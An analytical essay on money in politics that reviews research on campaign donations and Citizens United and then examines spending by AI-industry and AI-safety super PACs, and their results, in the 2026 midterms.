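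In *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), Lax, Phillips and Zelizer examined 49 Senate votes and concluded that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent. When affluent constituents disagreed with a senator's party base, the senator was more likely to follow the base.

Gilens suspected that income brings political influence mainly through campaign donations. Canes-Wrone and Miller could test this because they measured the opinions of non-donors in the top tenth of incomes. In most of their comparisons, those opinions had no significant effect on House votes after accounting for donors' opinions, although they did for Republicans taken separately. Affluent people may therefore gain influence mainly by donating. Neither side's research shows much about super PAC donors, since someone at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012.

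### Issues that voters do not follow

McKay argues that contributions work best when a single legislator can give the donor a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. Voters cannot punish a legislator for a favor they don't know about. A legislator is also less likely to have firm views on an obscure question, and may have only lobbyists to ask about it. On abortion or taxes, the legislator's party and voters have usually settled the matter before a donor gets in touch.

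AI policy fit this description when few people outside the industry followed it. By 2026, AI policy as a whole no longer did, because candidates and super PACs were fighting over it in public. A member who voted to override every state AI law could expect an opponent to mention it. But much of what matters to AI companies depends on how bills are worded. A few words added to the Obernolte–Trahan draft's limits on state laws could decide whether a state chatbot law survives. A federal bill with a higher revenue threshold than New York's RAISE Act could exempt a particular company, and very few voters would notice.

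Public attention to a bill may not extend to its details. The Affordable Care Act was one of the most closely watched bills in decades, yet McKay found that donors were more likely to get the amendments they asked for. AI bills do have unusually many expert readers, because companies and safety-aligned groups both look for changes that would hurt them. Super PAC advertising could add to this scrutiny by prompting reporters to ask what its funders want, while a lobbyist's $3,500 check to a member of the committee writing the bill is much less likely to make the news.

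## What happened when states and courts changed the limits

Every member of Congress raises money under the same federal rules, so comparing members cannot show how those rules affect them. State rules vary, and in 2010 the Supreme Court changed them in nearly half the states on the same day.

### *Citizens United* as a natural experiment

Before *Citizens United*, 23 states barred corporations from making independent expenditures in state elections, and 15 of those also barred unions. The ruling voided these bans and did not change the law in the other 27 states. Because the Court imposed the change, researchers can largely set aside the concern that states lifted their bans when business was already gaining influence there.

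The ruling changed spending. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compared the elections of 2006 and 2008 with those of 2012 to 2016 in states with consistent records. Independent expenditures rose 127 percent in states that lost their bans and 48 percent elsewhere. Corporations' share of corporate and union spending in those states rose from 44 to 68 percent, slightly above the 62 percent in states that had never had a ban.

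Most studies of the ruling use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Republicans' chances of winning a state legislative race had changed like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had banned corporate spending | 44% | 54% | +10 points |
| States with no ban | 48% | 54% | +6 points |

Republicans gained 6 points even where the law stayed the same, so a researcher would credit the ruling with only the other 4.

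This subtraction works only if both groups of states would have changed by the same amount without the ruling, which is doubtful. The first election after *Citizens United* was the Republican landslide of 2010, and Democrats lost heavily in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which had all banned corporate spending. If the recession alone would have given Republicans 3 extra points in the states with bans, the ruling's true effect in the example is 1 point. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before 2010, but states with similar histories can still react differently to a national landslide. Later elections are also hard to interpret because Republicans who won in 2010 drew many of the new districts that legislators ran in from 2012.

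### Who won seats

*Money Talks* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2012) applied the method to 31,080 state elections and estimated that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning by about 2 percentage points. The published version, *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), put the gain at about 4 points in state house races, and at 10 points or more in several states. In a chamber with 100 seats, a 4-point gain means four more Republicans on average, enough to turn a 52–48 Democratic majority into a Republican one. The ruling also seemed to make Republican incumbents more likely to seek reelection and Democrats less likely to contest a seat.

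Nour Abdul-Razzak, Carlo Prato and Stephane Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, also found that Republicans won more often and that legislatures became more conservative as a result. The effect varied with the power of a state's labor unions and how closely its businesses aligned with the Republican Party. They found no effect on polarization. A legislature can move right without the parties moving apart if Republicans replace Democrats. According to Gilens and colleagues, a 2019 study by Anna Harvey and Taylor Mattia also found Republican gains, but it found that Republican legislators themselves became more conservative.

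Other studies give less support to the idea that outside money changed who won. Balles (2022) found that the ruling increased neither the total number of television ads in races for governor nor the share supporting Republicans. Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner (2014) used records from before the ruling to compare states with and without bans, and found little effect on the balance between the parties or on incumbents' success.

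The three studies that found Republican gains should count for more than La Raja and Schaffner's comparison, because states that choose to ban corporate spending differ from other states in many ways. But all three rely on the same ruling and the same group of states, so a flaw in the comparison would affect them all. Klumpp's estimate doubled between draft and publication, which suggests that the size of the effect depends on the researchers' choices. The most likely effect is a modest Republican gain.

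Republicans benefited because corporations had more money ready to spend than unions did and more often preferred Republicans. AI companies and investors support candidates in both parties. If AI policy works the same way, unlimited spending should help candidates on whichever side of the AI debate can raise more money, regardless of party.

### Whether policy changed

Gilens and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the claim that outside money changes policy. For each state that lost its ban, they built a "synthetic" comparison state, a weighted average of states that never had a ban. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the real state's policy from 2000 to 2009. They then measured how far the two diverged from 2010 to 2016.

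The top corporate income tax rate fell by about 4 percent relative to the comparison. In the eight states that had banned corporate but not union spending, it fell by about 8 percent. These are percentages of the rate itself, so in a state with a 7 percent tax, a 4 percent reduction lowers the rate to about 6.7 percent and saves a company with $10 million in taxable profit about $28,000 a year. Laws on civil lawsuits also became more favorable to corporate defendants, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

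Gilens and colleagues found no significant change in laws on abortion, gun control or the government's power to take private property. Republicans care about abortion and guns, but most companies have little at stake in either. If the whole effect had come from electing more Republicans, laws on those two issues should have become more conservative too. The researchers also adjusted for party control of the state government, so their tax estimate mostly reflects changes in what legislators did apart from shifts in party control.

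Independent spending by corporations and unions equaled only about a fifth of what candidates for state office raised. Gilens and colleagues suggest that companies didn't need to spend more, as long as officeholders knew they could. Chamon and Kaplan had predicted this threat effect, though Gilens and colleagues did not observe any threats. Donors may also have gained influence inside the Republican Party, as Harvey and Mattia's results suggest.

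Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson studied state taxes and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), they reported no statistically or economically significant effect on any tax policy they examined. They also found no such effect when states first introduced bans. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they listed sales taxes, investment credits and special tax breaks for individual companies among the policies that did not change. They wrote that corporate spending was unlikely to "substantially" drive tax policy, but accepted that it might affect other rules.

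The two teams studied the same ruling in the same states, so at least one result depends on the method. Failing to detect an effect does not rule out one as small as 4 percent. But Gilens and colleagues' larger estimate rests on only eight states. It is reasonable to conclude that *Citizens United* did not transform state taxes and may have lowered them slightly.

Taxes may also be a poor guide to AI policy. Every profitable company gains from a lower corporate tax, so each has reason to leave the political spending to others. Much of the benefit of a law overriding state AI rules would go to a few large developers and their investors, so they have more reason to spend their own money on it. They also face organized opponents with money to spend, which companies seeking a slightly lower tax rate often do not.

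### Limits on donations to candidates

States also set their own limits on donations to candidates, and the effect of a limit seems to depend on whose money it restricts. In a 2016 article, Michael Barber, who also surveyed Senate donors by mail, compared contribution limits with the ideology of state legislators over about two decades. The legislators who won were more polarized when states let individuals give more, but more moderate when states let PACs give more. Individual donors tend to favor strongly ideological candidates, while many PACs want access and give to moderates who are likely to hold power.

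Barber's result implies that raising the $3,500 federal limit on individual donations would give more influence to people who donate out of conviction, while raising the limit for traditional PACs would give more influence to companies that want a working relationship with whoever wins. It is less useful for predicting which AI policies would benefit, because views on AI do not follow the left–right scale that Barber used.

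Banning a type of donor can matter more than capping how much donors can give. Andrew Hall found that when states barred corporations from giving to candidates, Democrats received a larger share of the money and won more state senate seats.

Opponents of tighter limits often argue that limits merely divert money. The law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan compared political money to water, which "has to go somewhere." A wealthy donor who may give a candidate only $1,000 can send the rest to a super PAC that the candidate doesn't control. The evidence for this diversion is limited. Christopher Witko found that states' bans on corporate or union donations were associated with changes in how many of those organizations took part in elections, but that caps on the size of donations were not. His study counted organizations rather than dollars, so it cannot show how much money a cap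 diverts.

The experience of 2010 also counts against the strongest version of the argument, because independent spending grew much faster where a ban ended. If companies had already found equally good routes around the bans, ending them should have changed very little. Diverted money is also less useful, since a super PAC pays more for airtime and cannot pay a candidate's staff. A lower cap can therefore weaken a donor's influence even if the donor spends just as much.

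### Vouchers and matching funds

Some cities have instead given people who don't usually donate the means to do so. Seattle mails residents four $25 vouchers, which they can assign to candidates for city office who accept limits on fundraising and spending. The city then pays the candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022) compared Seattle with other cities in Washington and California before and after the program began in 2017. They estimated that the program increased the number of donors by about 350 percent and total contributions by 53 percent. More candidates ran, and incumbents won less often.

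Fewer than one in ten Seattle residents have used their vouchers in a typical election. Brian McCabe and Jennifer Heerwig found that voucher users in 2017 were more representative of the city than cash donors were, but still older, whiter and better off than the city's voters as a whole.

New York City pays participating candidates up to $8 for each dollar that a city resident gives, up to a modest limit per donor, so a $25 gift can be worth $225. With full matching, 32 people giving $25 can equal one donor who gives $7,000, which would otherwise take 280 people. In a 2012 study of an earlier version of the program that paid $6 for each dollar, the Brennan Center and the Campaign Finance Institute found that almost 90 percent of the city's small census areas had at least one small donor to a city council candidate. The figure was about 30 percent for state assembly candidates, who had no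 matching funds then. Council races may attract more local donors for other reasons, so matching probably explains only part of the difference.

Neither program covers elections to Congress. A federal version would reduce the advantage that capped donations give to causes with a few thousand well-paid supporters, including AI companies' employees and many safety-aligned donors. It would do less to counter super PACs. Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's PAC in Seattle's 2019 council elections, two years after the vouchers began, though most of the candidates the PAC supported lost. Public funding also cannot increase in response to such spending, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's policy of giving publicly funded candidates extra money when an opponent or an outside group outspent them.

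### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, Maine voters approved a $5,000 annual limit on what a person or organization may give a PAC for independent expenditures in state and local races, with nearly 75 percent in favor. Fortune (2024) reported that state law already capped individual donations for a general election at $1,950 to a candidate for governor and $475 to a candidate for the legislature, but did not limit gifts to PACs. Massachusetts's attorney general blocked a similar ballot measure on constitutional grounds.

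The measure's supporters wanted a lawsuit. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor whose organization, Equal Citizens, backed the measure, hopes to bring the question to the Supreme Court, which has never ruled on limits on donations to super PACs. Two PACs tied to a Republican state legislator sued within weeks. On July 15, 2025, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine permanently blocked the cap in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*.

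Defenders of Maine's measure begin with the distinction *Buckley* drew between contributions and spending. Equal Citizens (2025) argued that the measure limits contributions, and that the Supreme Court has long let states do this to prevent corrupt exchanges. *Citizens United*, by contrast, struck down a limit on spending.

In *If not now, when?*, Lessig (2026) argued that the appeals court in *SpeechNow* was wrong. *Citizens United* treated independent spending as safe because the law stops the spender and the candidate from coordinating, but no such rule stops a candidate from coordinating with a super PAC's donor. A candidate could promise an investor her vote on an AI bill in exchange for a $10 million gift to a super PAC that supports her. If the super PAC knew nothing of the deal and chose its own ads, its spending would be independent even though the gift was a bribe. Prosecutors who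 discovered the deal could charge both the candidate and the investor, but *Buckley* let Congress cap donations to candidates partly because bribery laws reach only the most blatant deals.

The district court accepted that a gift to a super PAC could be part of a corrupt deal, but said the Supreme Court had protected independent spending in *Citizens United* while accepting that it carried some risk of corruption. The district court thought the risk from donations to super PACs must be even smaller, because the donor is one step further from the candidate than the group that buys the ads. Several federal appeals courts and Alaska's supreme court had reasoned the same way.

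The defenders also offered a survey in which most respondents thought that gifts above $5,000 were likely to lead to corrupt deals. The court replied that the Supreme Court had dismissed similar evidence about appearances in *Citizens United*. The defenders' third argument was that the country's founders also meant to prevent "dependence corruption," in which officials come to rely on people other than their voters. The court said that precedent allowed it to consider only exchanges of money for official acts, and the defenders acknowledged raising the point mainly to preserve it for a higher court.

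Lessig explains better than the district court how a corrupt deal could happen. The court measured risk by counting the steps between donor and candidate, but the donor can skip those steps by talking to the candidate directly. Still, a trial judge has little freedom to depart from *Citizens United*, and nearly all the precedents favor the challengers.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maine, heard the case on July 29, 2026. Neal Katyal, a former acting U.S. solicitor general, defended the cap, according to NOTUS's *Maine Makes Its Legal Case for Kneecapping Super PACs*. Judge Ojetta Rogeriee Thompson asked the challengers' lawyer whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC set up for one candidate would at least look corrupt, News From The States reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) filed a brief against the cap. One of its lawyers, Andrew Woodson, was later nominated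 to the FEC. The appeal was still pending in early December, so the 2025 ruling still stood and Maine could not enforce its limit.

Lessig told the Sun Journal that a victory could revive the federal limit on gifts to super PACs by 2028. Under the $5,000 annual limit that applies to traditional PACs, replacing one $10 million gift would take 2,000 donors. But the Supreme Court would probably have to agree first, and it has been removing limits. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Limits on Political Party Coordinated Expenditures* (2026) described that June's party-spending decision as further evidence that the Court is willing to remove them.

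Supporters of a cap often cite the growth in spending by billionaires. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, reported that over 80 percent of what billionaires spent on the 2024 elections went through channels that were illegal before *Citizens United*. Closing those channels would not stop all of the spending, because an AI investor could still pay for ads directly, which *Buckley* protects. The investor would be subject to the coordination rules, and the ads would have to name the investor instead of a super PAC that few voters recognize. If Ridout and his colleagues are right that disclosing donors weakens attack ads, naming the investor would by itself make the money less effective.

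### Restricting corporate spending

Campaigners in Montana and legislators in Hawaii have pursued a different theory, which targets companies rather than super PACs. States create corporations and decide what powers to give them, so under this theory a state could stop granting them the power to spend money on elections. Supporters say this would not violate *Citizens United*, because the ruling protects a corporation's right to use the powers it has and does not require a state to grant any particular power.

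Opponents reply that a state would be making a company give up its freedom of speech in return for a corporate charter. The majority in *Citizens United* wrote that a state cannot demand the loss of First Amendment rights in exchange for the advantages of incorporation. In a related case after that ruling, Montana's supreme court upheld the state's 1912 ban on corporate political spending, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2012 without hearing oral argument. The new theory is different enough that courts would have to address it, but its supporters need judges to treat withdrawing a power as something other than banning speech.

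Maine tried a narrower restriction in 2023, when its voters barred companies from spending on elections if a foreign government owns 5 percent or more of them. The state argued that it may keep foreign governments out of its elections. Companies replied that the law would silence American businesses because of a small foreign stake. The First Circuit upheld a temporary order against the law in July 2025, according to the Maine Ethics Commission. Erikson (2026) reported in *Free Speech For People’s Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine’s Decision* that the district court permanently blocked important parts of the law in the fall of 2026.

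Even if courts upheld them, these restrictions would affect only some of the money in AI politics. A company could no longer give its revenue to a super PAC, but its founders and investors could still give their own money.

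## What AI super PACs spent in 2025 and 2026, and how their candidates did

AI investors began organizing for the midterms in August 2025, and they copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy. The crypto super PAC Fairshake had raised a very large sum, attacked a few politicians it considered hostile, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. But AI companies disagree about regulation more than crypto companies did, so by Election Day several networks of super PACs were spending on opposite sides.

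### Fairshake

Fairshake's best-known targets in 2024 were two Democrats. It spent about $10 million on ads against Representative Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California, and about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Both lost, though perhaps not because of the ads. Porter finished third in her primary, and Brown was running in a state that Donald Trump won easily. Fairshake still took credit for Brown's defeat (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

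Brown ran again in 2026, for the Ohio seat that JD Vance had left. He won, although crypto super PACs spent more than $64 million against him, nearly five times what they spent on any other race. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its side had won 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent.

White separated the races in which Fairshake's candidate was the favorite from the competitive ones. Fairshake's side won all 74 of the easy races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 wins in 92 races, just below Fairshake's own figure. Yet about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. The 74 easy wins are not evidence that the money worked, because those candidates would probably have won without it.

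Crypto money did better in primaries. The industry's super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. That fits the finding that ads matter more when voters cannot rely on party labels, although the super PACs may also have been good at picking strong candidates.

### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Their firm has invested in OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million with his wife, Anna, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said it was staying out of the midterms.

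Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI, and the politicians who support them, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. It wants a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Such a law would need support from both parties, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the network has a super PAC for each party. Think Big backs Democrats, and American Mission backs Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reported that the parent organization had paid out about $52 million by early November and sent $20 million to each of the two super PACs. A separate pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican candidates for the Senate.

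Meta concentrated on the states. It funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another for California legislative races. Totals for congressional races leave out these groups, so they understate what the industry spent on politics. AI companies have good reason to care who sits in state legislatures as long as Congress has not overridden state laws.

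### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future in order to oppose it. It supports binding safety rules for the most advanced AI models and objects to federal limits on state laws unless Congress adopts adequate protections of its own. Its central organization, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit called Public First Action, funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Public First PAC mostly passes money to the other two.

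The AI company Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. It barred the nonprofit from using the first $20 million to influence federal elections, though early news reports assumed the money would pay for campaign ads. Transformer, a publication about AI, revealed the restriction in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described the same restriction in October, after Anthropic's second gift.

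The restricted money can still pay for issue ads, which can help a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Public First Action ran one that told New Jersey voters the state needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him in support of AI safeguards.

Anthropic's money may also make it easier for the nonprofit to spend other donors' money on elections. Under the usual reading of tax law, political activity must make up less than half of a 501(c)(4) group's spending. FEC filings show that Public First Action sent its three super PACs $24.3 million. If it spent all of Anthropic's $40 million on public education, those transfers would be 38 percent of the combined $64.3 million. Without Anthropic's gifts, the nonprofit would need more than $24 million from other sources for nonpolitical work.

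Transformer pointed out that Public First looked like a much stronger rival to Leading the Future while people mistakenly thought it could spend Anthropic's fortune on campaigns. Public First could therefore gain some of the threat effect that Chamon and Kaplan described, even though it was not allowed to spend that money on elections.

Some of the network's donors are public because they gave directly to its super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First PAC $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley, gave $500,000. Two other super PACs often supported the same candidates: You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors included staff at Anthropic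 and OpenAI.

Public First is safety-aligned, but many of its known donors work in the AI industry. Some of them would profit if new rules hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. They may also fear advanced AI, as many of Anthropic's employees do. Donation records cannot show which motive mattered more.

### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, aimed to make AI money a liability for the candidates who benefited from it. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI safety rules and workers' rights. Its donors include tech workers and two unions for teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together.

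Guardrails Alliance had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June. In October it announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). They were two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California.

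A group like Guardrails Alliance could weaken an industry threat even if it cannot match the industry's spending. Legislators will value help from Leading the Future less if they expect that help to bring attacks from Guardrails Alliance.

### Pledged, raised and spent

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from about $43 million to $250 million. White's total, the largest, adds roughly $80 million in AI spending to $170 million from crypto. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. Because it counts gifts, that total includes money that Leading the Future had not spent and money from Anthropic that nobody could spend on elections.

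Reported fundraising totals for Leading the Future are also higher than its accounts suggest. Koltai reported that it had received $125 million, and Curi that it had raised more than $140 million. If the parent organization had collected $125 million and paid out $52 million, it would have had $73 million left, but the whole network had only $34 million in cash in its last report before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit, and some was probably pledged but never paid. Brockman also withdrew a $25 million donation in the fall after pressure from tech workers. Gage still listed $25 million from the Brockmans after the election, so the withdrawn donation appears to have been a second gift.

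The best evidence on spending comes from the independent expenditure reports that super PACs must file with the FEC soon after they spend the money. Gage used a tracker run by Transformer. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the total from another tracker, run by White. The table lists these totals alongside two earlier ones.

| Total spent | Who spent it | Period and races |
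|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs | Congressional races to mid-June |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First networks | Primaries |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs in Transformer's tracker | Whole cycle to November 6 |
| $79 million | AI-focused super PACs in White's tracker | 68 House and Senate seats, to early November |

Of the $72.3 million in Transformer's tracker, $27.9 million came from industry-aligned groups and $44.4 million from safety-aligned ones. The safety-aligned total includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as well as Public First and its allies.

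The industry figure is probably too low. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by mid-June, according to a count by the research organization OpenSecrets that Michigan Public reported. Stan, citing WIRED, wrote that the group spent about $10 million more on the general election. That adds up to about $33.5 million for this group alone. If Transformer's $44.4 million for safety-aligned groups is right, White's total leaves about $35 million for the industry, which fits these reports better. By either estimate, safety-aligned groups spent more on these elections than industry-aligned groups, although Leading the Future raised far more for elections than any single safety-aligned group.

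The FEC reports released on December 3 cover October 15 to November 23. They mainly add late donors and operating costs, and should not change the spending totals much, because super PACs have to report independent expenditures within a day or two as an election approaches. Some groups wait until after October 14 to make visible moves so that their finances stay hidden until after the election, according to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026).

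### Where the money went

Most of the money went to primaries. The two largest networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores's race in New York. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. White reported that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money combined went to competitive races, but crypto's spending in Ohio dominates that figure.

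Primaries in safe districts suit a group that wants to choose legislators but doesn't care about their party. In Texas, American Mission helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the group spent about $747,000 to support one of them, Chris Gober, which was nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. Matching that amount with capped donations would have taken 214 people giving $3,500 each.

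Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois's March primaries. Think Big backed two former members of Congress there: Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

North Carolina's 4th district is the clearest case in which AI money may have decided who holds a seat. Public First spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, in her March primary. She led by little more than 1,000 votes in a race headed for a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and went on to win. In the earlier example of a House primary with 60,000 voters, $1 million of outside advertising gained a candidate 380 to 1,600 votes. At those rates, $1.6 million would gain about 600 to 2,600 votes and change the margin by twice as much. Even the low end of that change, about 1,200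 votes, is larger than Foushee's lead.

That calculation assumes that all the money bought television ads and that nobody responded to them. A larger electorate would also change the numbers. Still, Foushee needed so few votes that it is reasonable to think Public First's money saved her seat in Congress. Public First is a safety-aligned group that drew on undisclosed donors as well as AI company employees.

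In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. Helping a candidate who is certain to win can reward a friendly legislator or begin a relationship with one, and it improves the group's win rate, but it cannot change who holds the seat. Public First had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by October 26.

### What the ads talked about

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which ran an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA," and American Mission, which called Gober a "MAGA warrior."

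Public First's super PACs did the same in Texas, where Defending Our Values ran ads to help Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy ran ads to help Democrat Colin Allred. The two groups' ads took opposite views of Trump. None of the ads in these four examples mentioned AI.

The ads were designed to win primaries, so most avoided AI. A Republican voter who dislikes AI companies may still want a loyal Trump supporter, and an ad about federal preemption would only remind that voter of the companies. Among the exceptions, an early ad against Bores attacked state AI laws like the one he had sponsored, and an Alliance for a Better Future ad in Kansas promoted AI.

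Polling gave candidates another reason to avoid the subject. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the survey, and people often overstate how much one fact would affect their vote. But voters also showed their hostility in November, when they opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

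A victory for a candidate backed by an AI super PAC is poor evidence of what voters want from AI policy, because the ads were about other issues. But legislators know who paid for the ads even if voters do not, so a super PAC can make a legislator grateful or afraid with an ad about immigration or Trump just as well as with one about AI.

### Results in the general election

Leading the Future spent money in three competitive general elections, by Gage's count, and its preferred candidate lost each one. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it supported Republican Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Spending totals for single races are only approximate. For the support Graham received, Transformer's tracker recorded $3.2 million, White counted nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff, and Stan reported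 $4.8 million.

The table gives the results of several other races in which AI groups spent money. Some of the spending took place in the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montana's 1st district | $590,428 from American Mission for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, then $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
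| Colorado's 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) and $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
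| Michigan Senate | About $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in 2026, and most of the losers in the table are Republicans. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters punished industry money or rewarded safety-aligned groups.

Public First supported candidates in both parties, so its results can be compared by party. Gage named eight of its candidates in addition to Scott Wiener, who ran in San Francisco. Of those eight, all three Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Leading the Future's three losing candidates in competitive races were also Republicans. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it supported in Florida, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Party alone correctly predicts 11 of these 12 results. The exception is Ricketts, a Republican who won and who also had $13.5 million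 in help from Fairshake.

Other groups' records show how strong the wave was. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, only 3 percent of the $345.1 million that SLF PAC, a Republican group, spent in called general elections went to the winning side, compared with 100 percent of the $281.5 million that WinSenate, a Democratic group, spent in such races. These percentages don't measure how effective each group's ads were.

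When Leading the Future promised money to Flint and two other Republicans in their primaries, Fox News described their districts as reliably Republican. By November, the wave had made Flint's seat competitive, and he lost it.

The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together has the same problem. Gage reported that all 11 of their targets lost, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the two groups targeted only ten people, nine of them Republicans. Husted lost even though crypto super PACs had spent $64 million on his side.

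Gomez, the California Democrat, lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, so a swing toward Democrats cannot explain his defeat. He may have lost because voters wanted someone further left. Guardrails Alliance divided its $1.2 million among three races, and a single upset is weak evidence that its ads worked.

A fair test would compare candidates supported by AI groups with similar candidates in similar districts who had no such support. If Republicans with industry money did three points worse than comparable Republicans without it, that would suggest backlash. A list of winners and losers cannot show such a difference, or whether a losing candidate would have lost by more without the money.

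The results may still affect how legislators judge the threat of future spending. Fairshake's boast about ending careers is less frightening now that Brown is back in the Senate. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. That money gives it power over legislators only if they think an attack would do them much harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

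### Hidden donors and hidden vendors

Public First's network hid more about the sources of its election money than Leading the Future's did. Transformer criticized the network for this in the spring in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. At that point, Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs without naming the donors. By November, the transfers had reached $24.3 million. If Public First Action obeyed the condition on Anthropic's gifts, all of that money came from other donors, whose identities are not public.

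Cohen, the researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that raising money this way "seems pretty standard." Both parties do use such nonprofits, but Public First lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue and asks AI companies to disclose far more than it does. An undisclosed donor might be an idealist, or an investor who would gain from rules that burden a competitor.

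Leading the Future names the donors to its super PAC. It also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose other donors are secret, though Transformer found that the nonprofit was not Leading the Future's main tool for influencing elections. One disclosed gift of $100,000 came indirectly from the AI company Perplexity, which is barred from giving to super PACs because it is a federal contractor. The money came through a legally separate company called Perplex AI.

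Leading the Future's main disclosure dispute is about who received its money. In May, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against Think Big and American Mission. According to the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, each super PAC had paid more than 90 percent of its spending to one new company, Lantern Production Consultants for Think Big and Summit Ridge Media Group for American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their official locations.

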